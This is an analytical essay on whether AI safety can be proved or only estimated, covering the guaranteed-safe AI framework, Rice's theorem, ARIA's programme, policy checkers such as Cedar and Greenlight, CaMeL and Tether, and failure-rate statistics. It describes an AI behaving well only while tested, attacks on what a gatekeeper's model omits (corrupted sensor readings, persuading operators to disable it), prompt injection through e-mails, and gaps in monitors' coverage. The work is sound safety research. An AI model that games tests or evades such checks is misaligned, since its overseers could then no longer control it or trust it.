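Dalrymple and colleagues count a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a proof that failure is impossible, a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, or, where no bound can be proved, an estimate of one that converges on the right value as computing power grows. People who think safety can only be estimated would have little trouble accepting the third option, so much of the dispute is about how to obtain the probabilities.

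Suppose the reactor's engineers believe that in any given minute their model is wrong with probability at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof covering n steps then gives a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

that the specification holds in the real world. A year has 525,600 minutes. With ε at one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without overheating. For a 99.9% chance, ε has to be about one in 525 million, or one modelling error in a thousand years of operation.

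The engineers have to get ε from plant records, tests on pumps and valves, or experts' judgment, because they can't derive it from a theorem about the gatekeeper. An estimator would use the same evidence.

The same holds for *fault trees*, diagrams that safety engineers use to calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If each of a reactor's two cooling pumps fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. That calculation is a small proof, but it relies on measured failure rates and on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If the pumps share a power supply that fails on one day in ten thousand, the reactor loses all its cooling about a hundred times as often as the calculation predicts.

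The calculation lets engineers estimate failure rates too low to measure directly. Nobody could run the plant for a million days to see both pumps fail, but running one pump for a thousand days is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but the 0.4% is itself a measured failure rate, and achieving it also required bridge builders to test their steel and leave wide margins for whatever their theory omits.

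### Adversaries more capable than the testers

Omohundro thinks that testing a whole system without proofs is inadequate against powerful AI adversaries. He argues that a complex system without a proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, and that as AI systems become more powerful, they will probably find and exploit every weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. They say that testers may miss a dangerous input that a more competent adversary finds. The AI being tested may also be the adversary, if it recognizes the test environment and behaves well until it is deployed.

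An AI that behaves well only during tests is a serious problem for testing. In the reactor example, the gatekeeper applies the same check whether the AI is honest or scheming, so the AI gains nothing by behaving well during tests. Because the check is an inequality that covers every setting, the AI can't get past it by being clever.

But a clever adversary would attack something the model omits. It could corrupt the temperature reading, or persuade an operator to switch the gatekeeper off for maintenance. The attack on Wi-Fi's four-way handshake likewise exploited a step that the proof did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, they propose extending the proofs to sensors, memory and processors, with a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering.

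Omohundro's claim is therefore most convincing for software that an attacker can reach only through a digital channel, because engineers can list every message that could arrive. It is much less convincing for an agent that talks to people, because a proof, like a test, can miss an attack the engineers did not think of.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people believe that mathematics has ruled out provable safety. They usually cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

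To see why, suppose someone had a procedure that could always determine whether a program will ever open the reactor's emergency vent. For any program P that has no access to the vent, we could write a program Q that runs P and then opens the vent if P finishes. Q opens the vent if and only if P finishes, so applying the procedure to Q would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the vent-checking procedure can't exist either.

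Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that could sort all programs correctly. Any number of individual programs can still have their own safety proofs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program with no way of sending commands to the vent will never open it. The theorem also doesn't affect the gatekeeper's proof or the proofs about the bank function and the 123 libraries.

When people raise the halting problem, Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Melo and colleagues (2025) develop this idea formally in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. They then argue that developers can build infinitely many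 provably aligned systems by combining a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that alignment should come from the architecture and that developers should also require the system to always halt.

The argument refutes the claim that Rice's theorem makes provable safety impossible. It doesn't show that any of these infinitely many systems would be useful, and companies don't build today's language models this way. They train a network first and then ask whether it is safe. A combination of safe operations can also be unsafe. Reading a password file may be harmless, and so may sending an e-mail, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the passwords. The method therefore works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined.

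Rice's theorem matters more when the agent writes and runs programs, because the gatekeeper must then check code that nobody designed to be verifiable. The gatekeeper can still be safe if it rejects every program submitted without a valid proof, but it will then reject some harmless ones too, as Franco and Gershenson's result on filters suggests.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the more sweeping claim that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. This claim rests largely on expert intuition. For instance, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would never veer far from its initial goal, except for a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computing. Another intuition in the paper is that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. That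 looks weaker now that AI has made it much easier to prove things about real software. The most recent example is the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Goertzel's doubt has held up better, because nobody has yet formally defined what it would mean for an AGI to stay close to its goal.

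### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The stronger objections are practical. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argues that the world cannot be modelled precisely enough for strong guarantees. He points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules from which one could derive the effects of an AI's actions.

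Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, in the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity, and that every engineering discipline has formal models and design rules. Even if he is right about the physics, the theory helps less than he suggests, because nobody can calculate the freezing point of water from the Standard Model alone. Physicists use a series of approximations, many of which they chose because they already knew from experiments how water behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws.

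They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. This is correct, but the reactor example shows the drawback.

Another reply is that to seriously endanger humanity, an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate model of the world. If the AI can have such a model, the argument goes, people can build one too. This seems hasty, because the AI's model might be a tangle of parameters that nobody can audit. A verifier also has to rule out every plan that would work, since an attacker needs only one. And an agent can cause plenty of harm without understanding the world at all, for example by sending refunds to the wrong people.

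Finally, they say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over a test suite whose designers never wrote their assumptions down. But a year-long trial in the real plant may reveal problems that nobody thought to model, such as limescale slowly blocking the pipes.

Dickson's other main objection is that a prediction about a physical system has to start from measurements, and no proof can establish that the measurements are right. Tamper-proof sensors stop an adversary from forging a reading, but they don't help if the thermometer is in the wrong place. Engineers can also compare readings with the model while the plant runs, and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two disagree. In the reactor, a rise of 9 degrees in one minute would show that something is wrong, since the model allows at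 most 7.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise too much. His main complaint about the guaranteed safe framework is that it only replaces the problem of convincing people that the AI is safe with the problem of convincing them that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend that effort on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

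In a published response to both critics, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, argues that a world model must be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the true figure is 20 or 49, and a proof that holds for the whole range holds for the true figure. Engineers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, and the limit of "at most 2 degrees" on the reactor's disturbance is an example.

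Hatfield-Dodds still does not believe that anyone can produce overapproximations that are both sound and informative for the systems people worry about. He also thinks that monitoring the system in operation, which he otherwise considers an excellent idea, would be pointless for someone who really had a guarantee. He is too harsh about monitoring, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor can detect when it isn't. But he has a point about the word "guarantee", which most people would take to mean more than a conditional assurance.

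Moving the difficulty helps if it ends up somewhere experts can examine it. An expert can read the reactor's one-line model, look for missing effects and dispute the figure of 2 degrees, but can't do the same with the parameters of a neural network. Threat modelling and world modelling also overlap, because somebody has to think of limescale before either method can deal with it.

For an agent that deals with people, the proof needs a model of human behaviour, which is no easier to judge than the agent itself. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that one that was would itself be an AGI. They propose listing a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the agent meets the specification for every one of them. This works for the shop's refund limit, which holds whatever the customer does. But suppose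 the specification says the agent must never talk a customer into a purchase he can't afford. A set of every possible reaction to a sales message includes the customer spending his rent money, so the proof fails for nearly any message the agent might send. Choosing a smaller set requires knowledge of human psychology that nobody has.

The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show the same gap. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the proposed specification is that the new program behaves the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. An engineer could start formalizing that today. For a medical AI, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". These describe what someone would have to formalize. Dalrymple and colleagues say that some of their examples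 are much more ambitious than others.

A more specific dispute concerned the machines that make custom DNA for laboratories, which could also make parts of a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to propose that these machines prove each sequence safe for humans, which he said would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that Hatfield-Dodds had misunderstood the proposal, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would come with a proof that it makes only those.

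That version is clearly feasible, and it shows how the framework tends to become practical. The proof shows only that a sequence is on the list, and the board still has to judge which sequences are safe. If the board permits a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it. Customers may also be able to join permitted fragments into something the board never considered. Researchers who want a new sequence will have to wait for approval.

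Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will accept such restrictions on AI in general. One proposal is to avoid general-purpose agents and use AI only as a tool for producing software with proofs. He expects machine learning to outperform ordinary software at many tasks, so companies that used only verified software would lose business. He also thinks the tool would become an agent, because users could ask it for the best next action as a series of commands, run the commands, and repeat.

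Omohundro holds that an AI that accepts only formally stated problems, and returns solutions with proofs, can solve any problem people want solved. But people can't state some of their problems formally, such as how to write a tactful reply to an angry customer.

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda vaporware and asked to see a demonstration. Its defenders replied that the framework was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test it, many with British government money.

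### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus for letting powerful AI act only through gatekeepers.

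The early grants followed that plan. In April 2025, nine British teams received funding to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also intended to give a single £18 million grant to an organization that would develop the machine-learning side of the programme.

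ARIA never awarded that grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end. The plan had been to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says the round was dropped because the plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and they did.

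Ammann took over as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people audit them. She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient instead. The first application is cybersecurity. She cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

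ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A further call is open for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate group of testers attack each verified system to look for flaws the proofs missed.

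There are few results so far. ARIA's programme page presents one outcome, from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. This is preparatory work, and the page describes no AI system that runs a supply chain, a power grid or a clinical trial under a proved guarantee.

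The change of direction fits the critics' predictions, because ARIA moved from hospitals and power grids towards software, where the world model can be a processor's manual and a list of what an attacker may do. But ARIA gave the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers as its reasons, and did not report that anyone had tried and failed to model a power grid. The programme therefore supports premise 2 only in its weaker sense, that nobody has done this yet, and could still produce evidence against the stronger sense. Ammann's plan keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed an active Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents in the world, led by Alessandro Abate, another co-author of the framework.

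## Proving limits on the actions an agent can take

Nobody knows how to formalize "never harm a customer", but "never refund more than 100 dollars without approval" is easy to formalize. A shop can enforce this rule without understanding how the language model works. The model only produces text, and another program has to turn that text into a payment. A policy checker between the two can inspect every request and refuse those that break a rule.

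Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells such a checker. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, because a prompt injection or a hallucination can lead it to violate any instructions in its prompt. Engineers can then prove properties of the checker's rules without having to analyze the model's billions of parameters.

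The reactor's gatekeeper worked in a similar way, but it needed a world model to predict the next temperature. The policy checker needs only the details of the request, such as the amount and the card number. This makes the proof much easier, but the proof covers only the requests, not their consequences.

### One refund rule, from English to enforcement

Suppose the shop's manager writes, "No refund above 100 dollars without approval." This sentence has to be translated into logic, and in AWS's service a language model can do that by writing it in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. Other software then checks that the translated rules refer to tools and fields that exist, and looks for rules that allow everything, forbid everything or contradict themselves. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, because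 its author wrote "and" instead of "or".

The translator has to settle questions that the manager's sentence leaves open. Does store credit count as a refund? Can the agent's supervisor approve one afterwards? Suppose the shop decides that store credit does count, and that "approved" means a manager has already approved this exact refund in the shop's own system. The shop also has three older rules, any of which is enough to allow a refund:

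```
A. allow if amount <= 100
B. allow if amount <= 500 and approved
C. allow if amount <= 250 and customer is Platinum
```

A solver now searches for a refund that these rules allow but the manager's sentence forbids. It has to satisfy

(A or B or C) and amount > 100 and not approved

Rule A can't apply, because the amount would have to be both above 100 and at most 100. Rule B requires approval, which the last condition excludes. But rule C allows a 150-dollar refund to a Platinum customer without approval. This satisfies every condition, so the solver returns it as a counterexample.

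The engineer adds a fourth rule:

```
D. forbid if amount > 100 and not approved
```

In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that allows it, so the checker allows a refund only if A, B or C holds and D doesn't. A counterexample would be a refund that is allowed even though D holds. That would require D to be both true and false, so the solver proves that no counterexample exists, whatever the amount, customer or order.

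The proof doesn't show that D was the right repair. Whoever wrote rule C may have meant to let Platinum customers skip approval. A solver can find the conflict but can't determine which rule the shop prefers.

Suppose the rules are live and the agent, after reading a complaint, requests a 150-dollar refund. The checker looks up the approval, finds none and refuses. The approval has to come from the manager's system, because if the agent could fill in that field itself, the rule would be worthless even though the proof would still be valid. AWS makes the same distinction in an example about discounts, where the customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter and the order quantity comes from the model.

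Anyone could check four rules by hand, and the checker would enforce rule D even if nobody had run a solver. Solvers are more useful when there are too many rules for anyone to keep in mind. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Even a small edit can mislead a careful reader. In one AWS example, an extra condition seems to tighten a restriction on discounts but actually loosens it, so an order for 73 limited-edition items goes from blocked to allowed.

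This analysis is feasible because Cedar has no loops and no memory. Rice's theorem, which is about programs in general, doesn't apply to a language this limited.

### Harm within the rules

Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, so it evaluates each one separately. An agent could send the wrong person 60 refunds of 100 dollars, or 6,000 dollars in total, without breaking the manager's rule. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only individual refunds.

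In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. Its rules can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). They can require one tool call to come before another, or limit a running total. The shop could require approval once a customer's refunds for the month total more than 100 dollars.

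That rule would stop the 60 refunds, but the agent could still send 100 dollars each to 60 people who aren't owed anything. A daily cap on all refunds would limit that loss too, but it would also delay refunds to honest customers during the January rush. The shop can keep tightening the rules until a person approves every payment, but then the agent could only prepare payments for that person to review.

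Limits on money are also the easy case, because the checker can compare amounts. But the agent's most common action is probably sending e-mail, and no rule about recipients or message length can stop it from telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use.

A checker that only blocks requests can't make the agent do anything, either. An agent that ignores every customer obeys all the shop's rules, just as the bank function that always returned zero satisfied its first specification. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, gave the rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A checker could stop the agent from cancelling a seat before it has booked another, but it couldn't make the agent find one.

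### Tracking where data came from

Some harmful requests look the same as harmless ones unless the checker has information about where their contents came from. For example, an agent can e-mail a customer their own street address, but sending them another customer's address would be a serious leak.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this kind of information to defend against prompt injection. One language model sees only the trusted instruction, such as the shop's order to process today's refund requests, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the customers' e-mails and extracts facts like order numbers, but it can't call any tools. A hidden instruction in an e-mail therefore can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call. *Operationalizing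 CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing e-mail can't stop sensitive data from leaving in a plausible message, but a check on the data's origin might.

CaMeL doesn't protect the shop from a customer who lies about a broken vase. The second model would extract the lie correctly, and the plan would pay out as intended. The design also makes some tasks harder, because the model that writes the plan can't read the e-mails and so can't adjust the plan when one contains something unexpected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL was much more secure than three other defences, with a "comparatively modest" reduction in completed tasks. The strength of its guarantee depends partly on the software that runs the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that even restricted Python has features that prevent strong guarantees about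 where data can go, and recommends a purpose-built language.

OpenShell, an agent sandbox from NVIDIA, controls what an agent can reach. A supervisor outside the agent checks outgoing requests and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent, and NVIDIA says it inserts them only after a request has passed the checks. In September 2026 NVIDIA described a "policy prover" for OpenShell, which uses formal logic to check whether "modeled permissions stay within operator-defined boundaries", including any access that connected services add. For the shop, such a proof might show that no combination of permissions lets the agent change the prices in the order database. That would be valuable because the refund limit depends on those prices. But NVIDIA's claim covers only modelled permissions, and an agent could still do harm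 with a permission the operator meant to grant.

### Agents that run their own commands

A refund request shows its amount and recipient. Coding agents are harder to check because they write and run programs, and a one-line command can start a script that reads hundreds of files and contacts several websites. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, developed mostly at Google, for such agents.

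Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back the command's network traffic and records its system calls. It translates those records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying a file or uploading one, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise, it discards both.

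Suppose an agent may upload a status report but must not leak a file that lists the company's servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report took on the list's "sensitive" label when the agent copied the list into it. A checker that looked only at the command would allow both uploads or block both.

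Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved in Lean that it has seven safety properties, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. The proofs cover sequences of permitted actions of any length. But they are about abstract actions, and no one has proved that Tether translates real commands into abstract actions correctly. If a program copies a secret file in a way that the tracing software misses, the label doesn't spread to the copy, and the theorem doesn't cover the copying because it is missing from the history of abstract actions.

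The team could only test that translation. They generated random routes for data through files and programs, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack the system. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions, as the team fixed the gaps it exposed. The 0% result comes from ten tasks in a simple artificial environment, so it is weak evidence about other attackers.

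The main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, the same runs also went to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each command.

| Checker | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

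Tether's perfect score applies only to runs whose actions it can track. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone to understand the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. They say no formal monitor can handle those runs. In another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, the agents used databases or background processes, which Tether can block outright but can't track. If these are all shares of the same totals, as the wording suggests, the perfect score covers about 36% of one benchmark and 6% of the other.

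Tether could also block more than 4.7% of harmless runs on tasks the team hasn't seen, because the team refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. Even at 4.7%, most alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 runs contain 100 attacks, and Tether would block those along with about 4,700 harmless runs, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false.

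Still, the comparison shows an advantage of fixed rules. When someone gets past Tether, the engineers can find the missing case and fix it permanently. Auto Mode, when given the policy, raised fewer false alarms than Tether, but it missed about one attack in nine, and its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

### What AWS claims for Greenlight

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which combines most of these steps in one service. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicts between the rules and searches for paths to resources the agent shouldn't reach. People then approve the rules, and a checker outside the agent enforces them on each tool call.

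In his keynote, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, called the result a proof that leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a rule the customer has specified, ITWeb reported. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the company's announcement as saying that Greenlight's accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

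Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* likewise reports his claim that Greenlight verifies every combination of actions "within a specified model". When explaining an earlier product, AWS wrote that automated reasoning gives "absolute certainty under given assumptions".

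Bice's version is accurate, but Garman's is only partly defensible. His claim that an agent can't break a specified rule is defensible if every action goes through the checker. His claim that misinterpretation is impossible isn't, because a language model can misinterpret a company's documents when it turns them into rules, before the proof begins. AWS has people approve the draft rules, which would be unnecessary if misinterpretation were impossible.

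Garman also argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Greenlight can stop only the errors that break a rule. If half of them do, and the agent recovers every time Greenlight blocks it, the chance rises to 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. An airline would still have to measure how often its agent makes errors that break no rule, and how those errors affect its passengers.

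Greenlight is too new to judge by its record. Delta Air Lines, for example, plans to use it to check that its agents follow the airline's policies.

### How much of the remaining risk can be measured

Even if all the proofs are correct, the shop may have the wrong rules. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. The shop can partly measure how good its rules are by replaying old requests and counting the legitimate ones that the rules would block, and Greenlight shows its users which recorded calls a proposed rule would affect. But a replay can't reveal a missing rule against a kind of harm that never appears in the records. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that writes a new policy for each task from the user's request. This could allow much tighter limits, since an agent that answers one complaint doesn't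 need to see other customers' orders, but each new policy could also contain new errors.

The translation's faithfulness is easier to measure. The manager could label 500 imaginary refund requests as allowed or forbidden, and an engineer could count how many the formal rules classify differently. Many of the examples should be close to the limits, where mistakes are most likely. AWS's automatic checks would miss a limit mistakenly written as $1,000 instead of $100, because both are sensible limits, but the manager's examples would expose the mistake.

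AWS itself claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. A proof is either valid or invalid, so the errors presumably come from translating between ordinary language and logic. AWS says in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

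The checker also has to cover every channel through which the agent can act. AWS's gateway enforces its rules only on the tool traffic passing through it, so a payment system with a separate connection to the agent would be outside the proof. Good design helps more than measurement here. If only the gateway holds the password to the payment system, the agent can't pay anyone without going through the checker. Engineers can then test for channels they have overlooked, as the Tether team did, but a test covers only the channels somebody thought to try.

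The harm done by permitted actions is the easiest of the four to estimate. The shop's staff can draw a random sample of the refunds that passed the checker, investigate each one and count the mistakes. Suppose that before the checker was added, the agent issued four wrong refunds per thousand e-mails, one of them above 100 dollars and without approval. The checker would stop that one, but the other three would still go out.

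Premise 3 therefore holds for the refund agent, and for almost any agent with enough freedom to be useful. But the proof makes the agent's failures easier to estimate, because no wrong refund can now exceed 100 dollars unless a manager approved it. The staff still have to estimate how often smaller wrong refunds happen, and the shop can trust that estimate more if they check more refunds.

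## How many trials a claimed failure rate needs

An agent that gets one refund in fifty wrong has a 13% chance of handling 100 refunds without a mistake. If a shop's staff check 100 refunds and find no mistakes, the agent could still have that failure rate. Premise 4, that trials can yield estimates of failure rates, is true, but the number of trials limits how low a rate anyone can claim. The usual formulas also depend on the runs being independent, correctly graded and similar to real use.

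### No failures in a thousand runs

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen e-mails in a test and issues no wrong refunds. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That probability is 37% if p is 0.1%, 5% if p is 0.3%, and less than one in 20,000 if p is 1%. The engineers can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% with great confidence, but not one of 0.1%.

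The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. To find it for n runs, the engineers solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Time on one copy, at a minute per run |
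|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The 95% describes the method, not this particular agent. If many engineers tested many agents this way, the true rate would exceed the bound in at most 5% of the tests. That limit no longer holds for the reported tests if people choose which ones to report. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so a supplier that ran the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one failure-free result to advertise.

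Safety standards use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a table from the international standard IEC 61508 for software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. To qualify for the highest safety level on its record alone, such software needs 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%. These totals are 3 and 4.6 divided by a failure rate of one in 100,000 demands.

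### When some of the runs fail

If there are failures, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. Its upper end is the rate at which a test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which a test would produce that number or more only 2.5% of the time. (With no failures, the upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

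For four wrong refunds in 1,000 e-mails, the interval runs from 0.11% to 1.02%. At 10,000 e-mails a day and 30 dollars per wrong refund, the shop could be losing between about 330 and 3,060 dollars a day. If the engineers had found 40 wrong refunds in 10,000 e-mails, the measured rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 0.29% and 0.54%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

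### What a prior contributes

The shop's manager probably wants to know how likely it is that the agent's failure rate is below 0.3%, and a confidence bound doesn't give her that probability. Bayesian statistics does, but she has to start with a *prior*, a description of how likely she considered each possible rate before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After k failures in n runs, they become α + k and β + n − k, and her estimate of the rate is

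(α + k) / (α + β + n)

If she considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, α and β are both 1. After 1,000 clean runs, her estimate is about 0.1%, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.299%. That limit is almost the same as the 0.3% given by the rule of three.

Now suppose the supplier persuades her to start with β = 9,001, because similar agents have done well in other shops. The same 1,000 clean runs give her a limit of 0.03%, as if she had seen 10,000 of them, but 9,000 of those come from the supplier's argument. The limit is justified only if the other shops kept good records and receive similar e-mail.

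Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much the prior contributes for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer's prior has parameters a and b, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing simplifies to t₀ / (t₀ + t) for an observer who starts with no opinion. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

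They also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8%, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

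In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which fails on average once in ten billion hours. With a single copy running, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

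Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

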